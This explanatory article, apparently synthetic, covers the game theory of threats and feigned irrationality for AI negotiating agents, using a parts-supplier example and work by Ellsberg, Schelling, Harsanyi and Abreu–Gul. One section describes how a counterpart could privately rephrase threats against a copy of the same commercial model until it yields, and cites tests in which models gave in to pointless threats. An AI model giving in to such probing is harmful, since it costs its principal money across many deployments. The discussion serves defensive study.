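# How AI negotiating agents should respond to counterparts who may be feigning irrationality

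## What makes a threat from a possibly irrational counterpart hard to answer?

An AI negotiating agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that bargains over prices, deliveries or other terms for a person or organisation, called its principal, who bears the result. The other party, human or AI, is its counterpart. An agent can weigh most of a counterpart's requests like any other offer, but not a threat, which here means a statement that the counterpart will do harm, and leave itself worse off too, unless it gets what it demands. Economists and military strategists have studied such threats since the 1950s, and part of their work concerns people who are, or seem to be, too reckless to care about the harm to themselves.

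Take an AI agent that buys parts for a manufacturer. A supplier with a signed order writes that it wants an extra $10,000, or it will cancel the shipment. Cancellation would cost the manufacturer $100,000 and the supplier $30,000. Measured against the original contract, the possible results are these:

| | Manufacturer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays | −$10,000 | +$10,000 |
| The agent refuses and the supplier ships | 0 | 0 |
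| The agent refuses and the supplier cancels | −$100,000 | −$30,000 |

Once the agent has refused, the supplier can no longer get the extra $10,000. It can either ship and lose nothing or cancel and lose $30,000. A supplier that cares about its own losses will therefore ship. If the agent is sure of this, it will refuse, and a supplier that foresees the refusal has no reason to make the threat. This argument holds for a single encounter that nobody else observes. In practice, as the online essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, a threatener may also care about the signal it sends to others.

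Daniel Ellsberg focused on this difficulty in a March 1959 lecture, later printed as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). He treats a threat as implausible by default, because carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener has to make it plausible enough, and Ellsberg lists four ways to do so: making an irrevocable commitment, putting up a forfeit that is lost by backing down, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener, and appearing, or actually being, irrational.

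In *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, Casselman retells Ellsberg's opening case, a New York bank robbery. A "little old lady" passed a teller a note saying that her glass held acid and that she would throw it in his face. The liquid was colourless, and the teller had no way to tell whether it was acid or whether she would throw it. He handed over $3,420.

### Why it can pay to seem reckless

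In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) describes a stranger at the front door who threatens to stab himself unless the householder gives him $10. The stranger has no power over the householder and would bear most of the harm himself, so the threat works only if he looks like someone who would carry it out. Bloodshot eyes therefore improve his chances. Schelling concluded that a perfectly rational person may wish to be less than fully rational. People often call this the "rationality of irrationality", a phrase that the journalist Jonathan Schell, quoted in History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?*, credited to Schelling.

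The same thing happens with the supplier. If the agent believes that the supplier does not care about losing $30,000, it rules out the middle row of the table and is left to choose between losing $10,000 and losing $100,000, so it pays. The supplier never has to show that its indifference was real, because the agent pays before the threat is tested.

Ellsberg gave another lecture that month, on the political uses of madness. *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019), a study of how leaders' perceived madness affects bargaining between states, distinguishes two easily confused ideas in the lecture. The first is unpredictability, where the victim thinks that the blackmailer is "at least 1% likely to do anything". The second is unusual payoffs, where the blackmailer is consistent and predictable but acts on values the victim did not expect, such as complete indifference to the costs of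 war.

A small chance that a counterpart will irrationally carry out a threat gives it more leverage in some negotiations than in others. A 1 per cent chance of nuclear war may be enough to make a government yield. But a 1 per cent chance of losing a $100,000 shipment is an average loss of $1,000, which isn't worth paying $10,000 to avoid. A supplier that merely seems erratic therefore has less leverage than one that seems not to care about money, unless the agent thinks the erratic supplier is more than 10 per cent likely to carry out its threat.

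A counterpart can also use recklessness without claiming to be mad. In *The Madman Myth*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) retell Schelling's example of two climbers roped together near a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where a gust of wind might take them both over. The supplier could similarly let the truck booking lapse while the argument goes on, which raises the chance of a cancellation that nobody chose.

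Ellsberg did not offer this as advice. The Dissenter's *Kissinger Vs. 'The Most Dangerous Man In America'* quotes his memoir, in which he recalls that Hitler was his main example and that imitating Hitler in this respect would "court disaster". Richard Nixon later adopted the tactic under the name "madman theory".

### What may lie behind the demand

Seen from the agent's side, quite different suppliers could have sent the same letter:

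- The owner may be mad in the ordinary sense, and deaf to any calculation of cost.
- The sales director may be angry about a past dispute and ready to lose $30,000 to hurt the manufacturer. The anger may pass by Monday.
- The firm may be stubborn. It has said a number and will not go back on it, whatever the number now costs.
- The supplier may have bound itself. Suppose it has signed a contract with a third party under which it forfeits $40,000 if it ships at the old price. Cancelling at $30,000 is now the cheaper course, and a perfectly sane supplier will take it.
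- Somebody may have made a mistake. A clerk has left the cancellation penalty out of the spreadsheet and thinks that the threat costs nothing.
- The supplier may know something that the agent does not. Another buyer is waiting, and cancelling would really cost it only $2,000, or would even bring a profit. In that last case the letter is hard bargaining and no threat at all, since carrying it out would not hurt the supplier.
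- Or the supplier has done the sums in the table, intends to ship whatever happens, and is acting.

Schelling used a house sale to show how a buyer can bind himself. The buyer values the house at $20,000 and bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who can see the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. But the seller can try to find the third party and pay to have the buyer released from the bet.

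Most of these counterparts are either committed types or pretenders. A committed type will carry out a threat if its demand is refused, even at a loss, whether from madness, anger, stubbornness or a binding promise. A pretender weighs costs and gains, and acts like a committed type because doing so may be to its advantage. A supplier who has made a mistake or has hidden information fits these terms less neatly, but may cancel just as a committed type would, at least until someone corrects the mistake. Schelling warned that an observer can seldom tell with confidence whether someone is using such a tactic by calculation, by instinct or by accident.

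### The forecast matters more than the diagnosis

The agent does not need to know which of these suppliers it faces, because the manufacturer loses $100,000 if the supplier cancels and nothing if it ships, whatever the reason. The agent can safely refuse a mad supplier that will ship anyway, but it should take a sane one with a $40,000 forfeit seriously. McManus sorts madness by expected behaviour for this reason. She notes that psychologists who examine the same person often disagree, and that opponents respond to what they expect a leader to do, so they should react to a successful pretence as they would to real madness. Sechser and Fuhrmann go further and call a leader's true state of mind "probably unknowable" and somewhat beside the point.

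This is right about the decision, but the diagnosis is arguably still useful, because the cause of a threat is evidence about how the counterpart will behave. If the agent suspects a mistake, it can send the supplier its own penalty clause. If the cause is anger, the agent has a reason to wait a few days. If it is a forfeit, the agent has a reason to ask who could waive it.

The cause of a counterpart's irrationality also affects whether paying helps. McManus distinguishes madness about a single issue from madness in everything a leader does, and she expects only the first to help in bargaining. Someone who is extreme about one issue will stop once he gets what he wants, but someone who might attack at any time, or who always wants more, gives the other side little reason to comply. In the supplier's case, suppose the chance of cancellation is 30 per cent if the agent refuses and still 25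 per cent if it pays, because the owner cancels orders on a whim. Paying $10,000 would then reduce the risk by five percentage points, which is worth only $5,000, so the agent should refuse even though the threat is more believable than most.

### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

Game theory is the study of situations in which each side's best move depends on what the other does. In a game with incomplete information, some players lack facts about the others, such as what they stand to gain or lose. The agent must guess how much the supplier minds losing $30,000, what the supplier thinks a cancellation would cost the manufacturer, what the supplier thinks the agent has guessed, and so on. For a long time theorists could do little with such games because this guessing has no natural end.

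Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, replaced this regress with an imaginary lottery. Before play begins, chance draws a type for each player, which consists of its costs, its aims and what it knows about the others. Each player sees only its own type, but everyone knows the odds. Harsanyi's example was two firms competing on price, each unsure of the other's costs. In that game chance makes four draws, two for the firms' costs and finances and two for how much each firm learns about its rival.

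A threatening letter is stronger evidence that a supplier is committed when fewer pretenders would send one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 suppliers in 100 are committed types, 95 are potential pretenders, and every committed type sends the letter. Before reading the letter, the agent puts the chance that a supplier is committed at 5 per cent, which is its prior belief. Its posterior belief, the chance it assigns after reading the letter, depends on how many pretenders also send it. If all 95 do, the letter carries no information and the posterior stays at 5 per cent. If only 19 do, 24 suppliers send the letter, 5 of them committed, and the posterior rises to about 21 per cent.

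How many people bluff depends on how agents answer. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each type of each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy, and each player's beliefs match what the others actually do. In this example, a pretender whose bluff fails loses $1,000 in goodwill, which is also an invented figure. If the agent always pays, all 95 pretenders write. Only 5 letters in 100 are then real, so refusing costs $5,000 on average and paying $10,000 is a mistake. If the agent always refuses, no pretender writes, so every letter comes from a committed type and refusing is a mistake.

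In equilibrium, about 45 of the 95 pretenders write, so one letter in ten is real. At that rate, refusing costs $10,000 on average, the same as paying. The agent pays one letter in eleven, chosen at random, so a pretender gains nothing on average whether it writes or stays silent.

No agent will have figures this precise. Harsanyi's main case assumes that everyone knows the odds of the lottery, which is a strong assumption when the agent has never dealt with the supplier. He extended the theory to players whose beliefs are inconsistent with one another, but the agent still needs a source for its estimates.

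### What changes when the target is an AI agent

All of this also applies to a human buyer, but an AI agent differs in what it is allowed to do, how many other agents behave like it, and how easily a counterpart can study it.

The agent acts within a mandate, the limits that its principal sets in advance. Schelling saw an advantage in this for any bargaining agent, since one whose instructions visibly cannot change is hard to pressure into concessions. If the supplier knows that the agent may not pay above the contract price, a supplier that is only feigning irrationality has no reason to threaten the agent, though it may go over the agent's head to the principal. A supplier that is truly committed to its threat will still cancel, and the manufacturer loses $100,000 because its agent could not spend $10,000 or call someone who could. If the principal loosens the limit and lets the agent approve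 extras of up to $10,000, a counterpart that finds this out will ask for $10,000.

An agent that gives in too easily may also have many copies with the same weakness, whereas a human buyer's weakness is limited to one person at one firm. If 1,000 manufacturers use the same model with similar instructions, a threatening letter that works on one will probably work on most of the others. At $10,000 each, such a letter could be worth up to $10 million to whoever finds it. The copies will not answer identically, because principals write different instructions and models vary from run to run, but they will be far more alike than 1,000 human buyers.

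A supplier with access to the same commercial model as the buyer's agent could easily find a threatening letter that works, by changing the wording in private until the model gives in. The supplier would have to guess the agent's instructions, which makes these trials less reliable, but it couldn't run them on a human buyer, who would notice the second attempt. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) ran similar trials for *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, writing 101 scenarios containing threats and recording whether language models gave in. They wanted to protect agents by giving them an extra goal that draws threats away from anything the principal cares about.

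The counterpart may itself be an AI. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) studies consumer negotiations in which one language model acts as buyer and another as seller, bargaining over real products. An AI counterpart shows no physical signs of rage, such as bloodshot eyes. A person feigning fury also has to keep up the act and may slip, whereas a seller's model can keep writing furious messages after one line of instruction.

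AI agents also make real commitment easier. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments could help AI agents cooperate but may also let them make credible threats. Such commitments may be credible only to the extent that humans can't intervene, which gives people a reason to hand the decision over to the AI. So when a supplier writes that its system will cancel at midnight and that nobody can stop it, this could be true, but a supplier that is bluffing can send the same message.

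### Two ways to be wrong

An agent can give in to threats too often or too rarely. Exploitable credulity is giving in more often than is justified by the chance that counterparts will carry out their threats, which gives counterparts a reason to pretend. If 5 of 100 threatening letters from suppliers are real, an agent that pays all 100 spends $1,000,000, while refusing them all would cost $500,000. The agent's spending will probably grow, because suppliers that would not otherwise have bluffed learn that bluffing works.

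Needless escalation means refusing or retaliating when giving in or compromising would have cost the principal less. If 30 of 100 letters are real, refusing them all costs $3,000,000, while paying them all costs $1,000,000. An agent also makes this error when it responds to an angry supplier by suing and loses a shipment that $4,000 and an apology would have saved.

Whether an agent has made either error depends on the odds it could have estimated at the time. An agent that refuses a threat with a 3 per cent chance of being carried out, and then loses the shipment, has been unlucky. Principals may find this hard to accept, because a cancelled shipment is obvious, while an unnecessary $10,000 payment looks like part of the normal price of parts. A principal that reviews only the disasters will tend to push its agent towards paying.

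## When should the agent give in to a single threat?

Faced with the supplier's letter, the agent has to weigh a certain loss of $10,000 against a possible loss of $100,000. Write c for the cost of giving in, H for the harm, and p for the chance that the counterpart carries out its threat after a refusal. Refusing then costs p × H on average, so the two answers cost the same when

p = c / H

This is the break-even probability. In the supplier's case it is 10,000 / 100,000, or 10 per cent. The agent should pay if it thinks cancellation is more likely than that, and refuse if it thinks it is less likely. Scholars of nuclear crises use a similar measure called "critical risk", the greatest chance of disaster that a government will accept rather than yield, and *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* gave it a basis in game theory.

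Estimating c and H takes most of the work. H is what the principal would still lose after doing what it can to limit the damage. If the manufacturer could buy the same parts elsewhere for an extra $40,000, H is $40,000 and the break-even probability rises to 25 per cent. The formula uses average dollars, so a firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $100,000 should enter a larger figure for H. Both c and H must be the principal's losses. The teller in the New York bank robbery was risking his own face to protect someone else's money, so his personal break-even probability was close to zero.

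If the counterpart might do the harm even after the agent gives in, like the owner who cancels orders on a whim, giving in has to reduce the probability of harm by more than c / H. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) applies the economist Reinhard Selten's model of kidnapping to ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. If a fifth of paying victims lose their files anyway because the decryption fails, the largest ransom the criminal can get falls by a fifth.

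Language models don't reliably apply even the simplest part of this. In preliminary tests on models of roughly GPT-4's generation, Oesterheld and colleagues found that some seemed inclined never to give in. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. A pointless threat is one where H is zero, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, so no payment is worth making to prevent it. They guess that the models did this because people in their training text rarely make a strange threat without some reason to think it will work. They eventually told the models in the prompt to weigh the harm, the cost of giving in and the likelihood that the threatener would act.

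### What a display of irrationality is worth as evidence

When a counterpart behaves recklessly, the agent should use Bayes' rule to update the odds that the counterpart is committed. It should multiply its prior odds by the probability that a committed counterpart would behave this way, divided by the probability that a pretender would. The update depends only on this ratio, so a letter that every committed counterpart and every pretender would send leaves the odds unchanged.

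Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 suppliers are committed and the other 980 might pretend to be, so the agent starts with a 2 per cent estimate that any given supplier is committed. The table shows the calculation for three displays, again with invented figures.

| What the agent learns | Committed types who do this | Pretenders who do this | Chance that this supplier is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
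| The supplier sends a furious letter | 12 of 20 | 490 of 980 | 12 / 502 = 2.4% |
| The supplier spends $6,000 on storage that it needs only if it cancels | 10 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 10 / 59 = 17% |
| The supplier once cancelled on a customer who had refused its demand | 18 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 18 / 116 = 16% |

The letter takes no effort to write, so pretenders write it nearly as often as committed types do, and the agent should still refuse. More letters add little evidence, because a pretender who can fake one can easily fake ten. An agent that wrongly treated ten letters as independent pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 1.2 ten times, put the probability that the counterpart is committed at about 11 per cent, and pay.

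The storage bill and the old cancellation both raise the estimate above 10 per cent. Few suppliers feigning irrationality would spend $6,000 on storage for a chance of getting $10,000. The cancellation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the supplier may have had another reason for it, such as the customer's bad credit. If the agent finds two such cancellations and they are independent, the estimate rises to about 62 per cent.

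Ransomware victims face a similar problem when criminals claim to have copied their data and threaten to publish it. In *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023) analysed 452 attacks from the files of the Dutch police and an incident response company, and described six in detail. In four, the criminals offered no evidence that they had the data. None of those victims was convinced, but two paid because they lacked adequate backups. No data from the four attacks appeared on a leak site. In the other two, the criminals sent a list of files. One victim saw customers' data on the list and paid, despite having backups. The other decided the files were unimportant and refused to pay, and the criminals published them.

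That last victim had good reason to believe the threat, but it could estimate the harm, H, from the list of files, and by that estimate it was right to refuse. Six cases can only illustrate the point, and the doubt in them was about whether the criminals had the data, not whether they were reckless. Meurs and colleagues also note that a criminal can obtain a list of files fairly easily without copying the files.

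Theorists of international crises have studied costly displays most closely. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes between sinking costs, which means spending money that is gone whatever happens, and tying hands, which means arranging to suffer a penalty for backing down. The storage bill is a sunk cost, and it deters a pretender that is sure of success only if it exceeds $10,000. The $40,000 forfeit described earlier ties the supplier's hands and, unlike the storage bill, turns a pretender into a committed type.

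In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and he calls it a puzzle that some real leaders do. Bluffing can occur if the available penalties are too small, according to *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026). A side that would not fight can then send the same signal as one that would, and back down when challenged. If the supplier forfeited only $10,000 by backing down, it would still ship after a refusal, because cancelling would cost it $30,000.

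Sawada and colleagues also found that a signal can be credible without costing much if the sender fixed the rule for sending it before knowing whether it would be willing to fight. They suggest using laws or automated algorithms to fix the rule. Suppose the supplier's ordering software releases the booked truck only once the owner has authorised a cancellation, and the agent can verify this. The release is then strong evidence, even though it costs almost nothing. Without the verification, it is no stronger evidence than another furious letter.

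### When pretenders choose whether to threaten

The table treats pretenders' habits as fixed, but they depend on how the agent responds, as in the earlier game of threatening letters. This example works through that game with new figures and no displays. Of every 1,000 suppliers, 20 are committed. They always make the threat, and always cancel if the agent refuses. The other 980 can stay silent and get nothing, or threaten. A pretender gains $10,000 if the agent pays. If the agent refuses, the pretender backs down, ships the parts and loses $5,000 in goodwill. Everyone knows these figures, but the agent can't tell which kind of supplier it faces.

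As before, pretenders can't all threaten or all stay silent in equilibrium. Some threaten and others don't, so both choices must be worth the same to them. The agent must also be indifferent between giving in and refusing, or it would always do one or the other. These two conditions determine how often pretenders threaten and how often the agent gives in.

The agent is indifferent between giving in and refusing when exactly 10 per cent of threats are real. Since 20 threats are real, there must be 200 in total, and the other 180 come from pretenders. This means about 18 per cent of the 980 pretenders make threats. In general, if m is the share of committed types and p* is the break-even probability, the share of pretenders who threaten is m(1 − p*) / [p*(1 − m)].

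A pretender is indifferent when its average gain from threatening is zero. If the agent gives in with probability q, this means that

q × $10,000 = (1 − q) × $5,000

and q is one third. The agent needn't toss a coin. It is enough that pretenders can't tell which third of threats will succeed.

Each side's behaviour here depends on what the other side stands to gain or lose. Suppose a trade association fines suppliers $10,000 for an empty threat, so that a failed bluff costs $15,000. As many pretenders threaten as before, because 10 per cent of threats must still be real to keep the agent indifferent between giving in and refusing. But the agent now gives in more often, 60 per cent of the time. Meurs and colleagues likewise warn that policies that make false claims costlier for criminals can have unintended consequences.

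*War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015) analyses a similar game between two countries. Country A can attack or keep the peace, and if it attacks, country B can surrender or retaliate. If B retaliates, a sane A accepts an armistice, while a crazy A, which always attacks, chooses total war. When there is a 1 per cent chance that A is crazy, and A is somewhat stronger than B, the probability of war is just over 10 per cent, and more than nine in ten of those wars are between two sane countries. Likewise, only 2 per cent of suppliers in the supplier game are committed, but 20 per cent make threats, and pretenders make 120 of the roughly 133 threats that the agent refuses.

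The pattern is the same when pretenders can choose between several kinds of madness. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) includes a version with three committed types, each with its own characteristic threat. The sane player divides its bluffs among all three threats and sometimes makes none. After any of the three threats, the chance that the threatener is committed is exactly one half. This figure follows from that game's payoffs, just as the 10 per cent figure follows from the payoffs in the supplier example.

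This balance no longer holds once more than 10 per cent of suppliers are committed. Suppose 150 of 1,000 suppliers are committed. Even if all 850 pretenders threaten, 15 per cent of threats are real, and refusing costs $15,000 on average against $10,000 for paying. The agent therefore always pays, so every pretender threatens and makes $10,000. The change is abrupt, because with slightly fewer than 100 committed suppliers, nearly all pretenders threaten but the agent gives in only a third of the time, and bluffing earns them nothing on average.

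Beer-quiche is the textbook game with this feature. A stranger watches what someone has for breakfast and then decides whether to pick a fight. *Signaling With Commitment* (2023) finds that tough people always order beer, while timid people order it sometimes when tough people are rare and always when tough people are common enough. Acharya and Grillo find a similar pattern for the madman strategy, which gains a country nothing on average when crazy types are rare on both sides but can start to benefit it as they become more common.

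A pretender can also get past the threshold by asking for less. A demand for $1,500 has a break-even probability of 1.5 per cent, so a 2 per cent share of committed suppliers is enough to make the agent pay every time. This works for any demand below $2,000, provided that committed suppliers make such small demands too. If they only ask for $10,000, the agent can infer that a supplier asking for $1,500 is pretending.

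### How the agent's own rule changes the odds

The value of a display as evidence depends on how suppliers expect the agent to respond to it. The storage bill looked like good evidence because a supplier that showed one had a 17 per cent chance of being committed. Suppose the agent therefore adopts a rule of paying any supplier that shows a storage bill, and suppliers find out. A pretender can now spend $6,000 to get $10,000, so all 980 pretenders show one. Still only 10 of the 20 committed suppliers have one, because they weren't trying to impress anyone. The chance that a supplier with a storage bill is committed drops to 10 in 990, about 1 per cent, which is lower than before the agent saw the bill.

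*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this problem in general, with examples such as a search engine that ranks websites by text their owners can rewrite. People manipulate data more when decisions depend on it more heavily, and this makes the data less informative. Someone who keeps re-estimating how much weight to give the data as people adapt might settle at 0.7. The paper shows that it is better to commit to a lower weight, say 0.6, even though people would then manipulate the data less and its accuracy would justify a weight of 0.75.

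Binding the agent in advance to refuse every threat does not reduce the manufacturer's average loss in this game. In equilibrium there are 200 threats per 1,000 suppliers, and each costs $10,000 on average whether the agent pays or refuses, which comes to $2,000 per supplier. If the agent binds itself to refuse and suppliers believe it, no pretender threatens, but the 20 committed suppliers in every 1,000 all cancel. Each cancellation costs $100,000, so the average loss is still $2,000 per supplier. The mix of losses changes from about 13 cancellations and 67 payments in equilibrium to 20 cancellations and no payments.

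A better commitment is to pay slightly fewer than one threat in three. Bluffing then loses a little on average, so pretenders stay silent and only the 20 committed suppliers threaten. The agent pays about a third of them, at an average cost of $70,000 per threat, or $1,400 per supplier. This takes Frankel and Kartik's advice to an extreme, since the agent knows that every threat is real and still refuses about two thirds of them. The commitment would be hard to keep in practice, because a principal who sees a real threat will want to override the rule, and suppliers who see one answer each can't easily check that the agent pays only a third of the time.

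### Where the assumptions matter

The result about refusing depends heavily on the assumption that a pretender never carries out its threat. A real pretender might let a truck booking lapse while it argues, or cancel once to protect its reputation. Suppose that 5 per cent of pretenders cancel after a refusal. The agent is now indifferent between giving in and refusing when 380 suppliers threaten, because refusing them all would lead to 38 cancellations (20 from committed suppliers and 18 from the 360 pretenders), which is 10 per cent of 380. Equilibrium play then costs $3,800 per supplier. A binding commitment to refuse, if suppliers believe it, still costs $2,000, because it stops pretenders from threatening at all. A small chance that pretenders will carry out their threats is therefore enough to make the commitment worthwhile.

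The game also has only one demand. If a supplier that gets $10,000 is likely to come back for another $15,000, the real cost of giving in is $25,000 and the break-even probability is 25 per cent.

Another assumption is that the agent can only pay or refuse. In the kidnapping model that Cartwright and colleagues use, the victim can make a counter-offer, and the chance of irrational destruction grows with the gap between the demand and the offer. Suppose the model uses the supplier's figures, with a 10 per cent chance of destruction if the victim offers nothing and no chance of arrest. The best reply to a demand for $10,000 is then to offer $5,000, which lowers the chance of destruction to 5 per cent and makes the average cost $9,750, slightly less than paying in full. The largest demand the victim will pay without haggling is $9,091. If there is no chance of irrational destruction, the criminal's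 best ransom demand falls to zero, because a criminal who would accept any offer can't credibly insist on a large one. Cartwright and colleagues stress that the probability that matters is the one the victim perceives.

They also consider a criminal who does not know how much the victim stands to lose, and so has to choose between a low demand that everyone will meet and a high one that some victims will refuse. An agent should therefore not reveal that a cancellation would cost the manufacturer $100,000. If the supplier believes the loss would be only $20,000, it will expect the agent to refuse a demand for $10,000 unless the threat looks at least 50 per cent likely to be real.

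### When the probabilities are guesses

An obvious objection is that nobody knows that 2 per cent of suppliers are committed. Ellsberg made a version of it in his blackmail lecture, where he treats estimates of risk as subjective and concludes that successful blackmail is an art and not a matter of logic alone. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where a decision maker knows the probabilities, from uncertainty, where she does not (Moscati and Zappia, 2024, *Between Worlds*). An agent threatened by a supplier it has never dealt with usually faces uncertainty.

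The objection is right about the estimates, but the agent usually needs to know only whether the true probability is above or below 10 per cent. Sensitivity analysis checks this by varying the estimate and seeing whether the decision changes. If every reasonable estimate is between 0.5 and 6 per cent, the agent should refuse, and if they run from 15 to 60 per cent, it should pay. A range such as 3 to 25 per cent is harder. On average, paying would waste $7,000 if the true probability is 3 per cent, and refusing would waste $15,000 if it is 25 per cent, which slightly favours paying.

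When the chance that the supplier is committed is close to 10 per cent, the agent's choice of answer matters much less than whether it can learn more. At exactly 10 per cent, giving in and refusing both cost $10,000 on average. An agent that knew for certain whether the supplier was committed would pay only the committed ones, at an average cost of $1,000. That information is worth up to $9,000, far more than a few calls to the supplier's other customers would cost.

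The agent could also handle uncertainty with a worst-case rule, choosing the answer whose worst outcome is least bad. With a range from 3 to 25 per cent, it would pay, since paying costs $10,000 and refusing could cost $25,000 on average. But if the agent puts no upper limit on the probability, the worst outcome of refusing is always the full $100,000. It will then pay any demand below that amount from anyone whose threat it can't rule out, which makes the rule extremely easy to exploit.

 

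Many people do something milder when the odds are ambiguous. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, observed that they act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimate. Suppose the agent does this by doubling its estimate of the chance that a threat is real, and suppliers know it. The agent is then indifferent between giving in and refusing when only 5 per cent of threats are real, so 400 suppliers threaten instead of 200. It still gives in a third of the time, because that rate depends on what pretenders stand to gain and lose. The manufacturer therefore suffers the same 13 or so cancellations per 1,000 suppliers but makes 133 payments instead of 67, and its average loss rises from $2,000 to about $2,670. Suppliers that know nothing about the agent's habits can't exploit them, and against those suppliers the extra caution does prevent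 some cancellations.

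## How long should the agent hold out against a counterpart who will not move?

In the threats considered so far, the supplier had to ship or cancel after one refusal. Many deadlocks have no such moment of decision. Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier are negotiating a new order that would earn them a combined $100,000. The supplier insists on $60,000, and the agent also asks for $60,000. Either side can end the dispute at any time by accepting the $40,000 left by the other's demand. Until one of them does, the value of the order shrinks by about 10 per cent a week. This is a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in while both lose from the delay.

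In this setting, a committed type is a player who always asks for the same share and never accepts less. All other players are ordinary and may pretend to be committed.

### If only the supplier might be committed

The economist Roger Myerson analysed the simplest case in a 1991 textbook, and *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) built on his result. In this case, everyone knows that the agent is ordinary, while the supplier has some small chance of being committed. Myerson showed that if the two sides can exchange offers quickly, the agent gives the supplier its full $60,000 almost at once, however small that chance is and whichever side is more patient.

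*Reputational Bargaining*, a survey by Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), explains the logic. The agent will hold out only if it thinks the supplier is fairly likely to give way soon. Each time the supplier doesn't, the agent has to raise its estimate of the chance that the supplier is committed. This can't go on forever, so there is some last date by which the agent accepts. But an ordinary supplier that has held out until the day before that date will hold out one more day to get $60,000, or something very close to it. The agent therefore gains almost nothing by waiting for the last day and should accept a day earlier. The same reasoning then applies to the day before, and so on back to the start.

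The agent did much better in the earlier game of single threats because a bluffing supplier had to back down after one refusal. In this game, the supplier can repeat its demand after a refusal, and everyone expects the agent to give in.

### If either side might be committed

Abreu and Gul let both sides build a reputation, meaning the probability that the other side assigns to a player's being committed. Suppose that the supplier is committed with probability 10 per cent and the agent with probability 2 per cent. (An agent might be committed because its principal has given it a limit that it cannot exceed.)

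Abreu and Gul prove that when offers are frequent, the only options that matter for an ordinary player are to keep asking for its original share or to accept the other side's terms. A compromise, such as an offer to split the difference, would reveal that the player is ordinary while the other side might still be committed. This is Myerson's case, in which the player ends up accepting the other side's demand anyway.

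The next step is to find how fast each side gives in. If the agent waits a week, it loses about 10 per cent of the 0.40 that it could have now, or 0.04. If the supplier gives in, the agent gets 0.60 instead of 0.40, a gain of 0.20. Waiting and accepting are therefore equally good for the agent when the supplier gives in at a rate of 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2 per week. If the supplier gave in faster than this, the agent would never accept, and if it gave in more slowly, the agent would accept at once. In either case the supplier would want to change its behaviour, so only a rate of 0.2 can last. In general, if players i and j demand shares αᵢ and αⱼ, and player i discounts the future at rate rᵢ, player j must give in at the rate

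λⱼ = rᵢ(1 − αⱼ) / (αᵢ + αⱼ − 1)

The example is symmetric, so the agent also gives in at a rate of 0.2 per week. At that rate, a player who is still holding out has about an 18 per cent chance of giving in during the following week.

Only ordinary players ever give in, so the longer a player holds out, the more likely it is to be committed. If a player starts with reputation z and does not give in at the very beginning, its reputation after t weeks is z × e^(λt), which reaches certainty at

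T = −ln(z) / λ

For the supplier this is −ln(0.10) / 0.2, or 11.5 weeks. For the agent it is −ln(0.02) / 0.2, or 19.6 weeks.

In equilibrium these two dates must coincide. If an ordinary agent became certain after 11.5 weeks that the supplier was committed, it would have no reason to keep waiting and would give in immediately. An ordinary supplier that foresaw this would stop giving in shortly before then, to collect the $60,000. Its rate of giving in would then fall below 0.2, which contradicts the previous step.

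The agent, which has the weaker reputation, therefore has to catch up at the start. Its reputation must jump from 2 to 10 per cent, which can happen only if many agents give in immediately. Of every 100 agents, 2 are committed. If 80 give in at once, 20 remain, and 2 in 20 is 10 per cent. The general formula for the chance that the weaker side w gives in at once against the stronger side s is

1 − z_w × z_s^(−λ_w/λ_s)

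which here is 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.80. This figure covers all agents, committed ones included. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, points out that the chance is higher for a player who is known to be ordinary. For an ordinary agent it is 80 in 98, or about 82 per cent.

If the agent does not concede at the start, both sides' reputations for being committed rise together, to 27 per cent after five weeks, 74 per cent after ten and 100 per cent after 11.5. The two sides fail to agree only if both are committed, which happens in 0.2 per cent of cases.

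An ordinary agent does equally well by giving in at once or later, so its expected share is the 0.40 it would get by giving in at once. An ordinary supplier gets 0.60 if the agent gives in at once, which happens with probability 0.8, and otherwise can expect 0.40. Its expected share is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56.

### What it costs to be known as reasonable

In the table, the supplier's chance of being committed stays at 10 per cent while the agent's varies. The shares are what ordinary players can expect.

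| Chance that the agent is committed | Who gives in at once | Latest end of the contest | Agent's share | Supplier's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent, always | Immediately | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2% | The agent, 80% of the time | 11.5 weeks | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 5% | The agent, 50% of the time | 11.5 weeks | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10% | Neither | 11.5 weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20% | The supplier, 50% of the time | 8 weeks | 0.50 | 0.40 |

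A tougher reputation doesn't help the agent until it exceeds the supplier's. Raising it from 2 to 10 per cent reduces what the supplier gets by 0.16, but all of that is lost to delay. At 20 per cent, the supplier has the weaker reputation and must make up the difference by giving in immediately half of the time, which raises the agent's share to 0.50.

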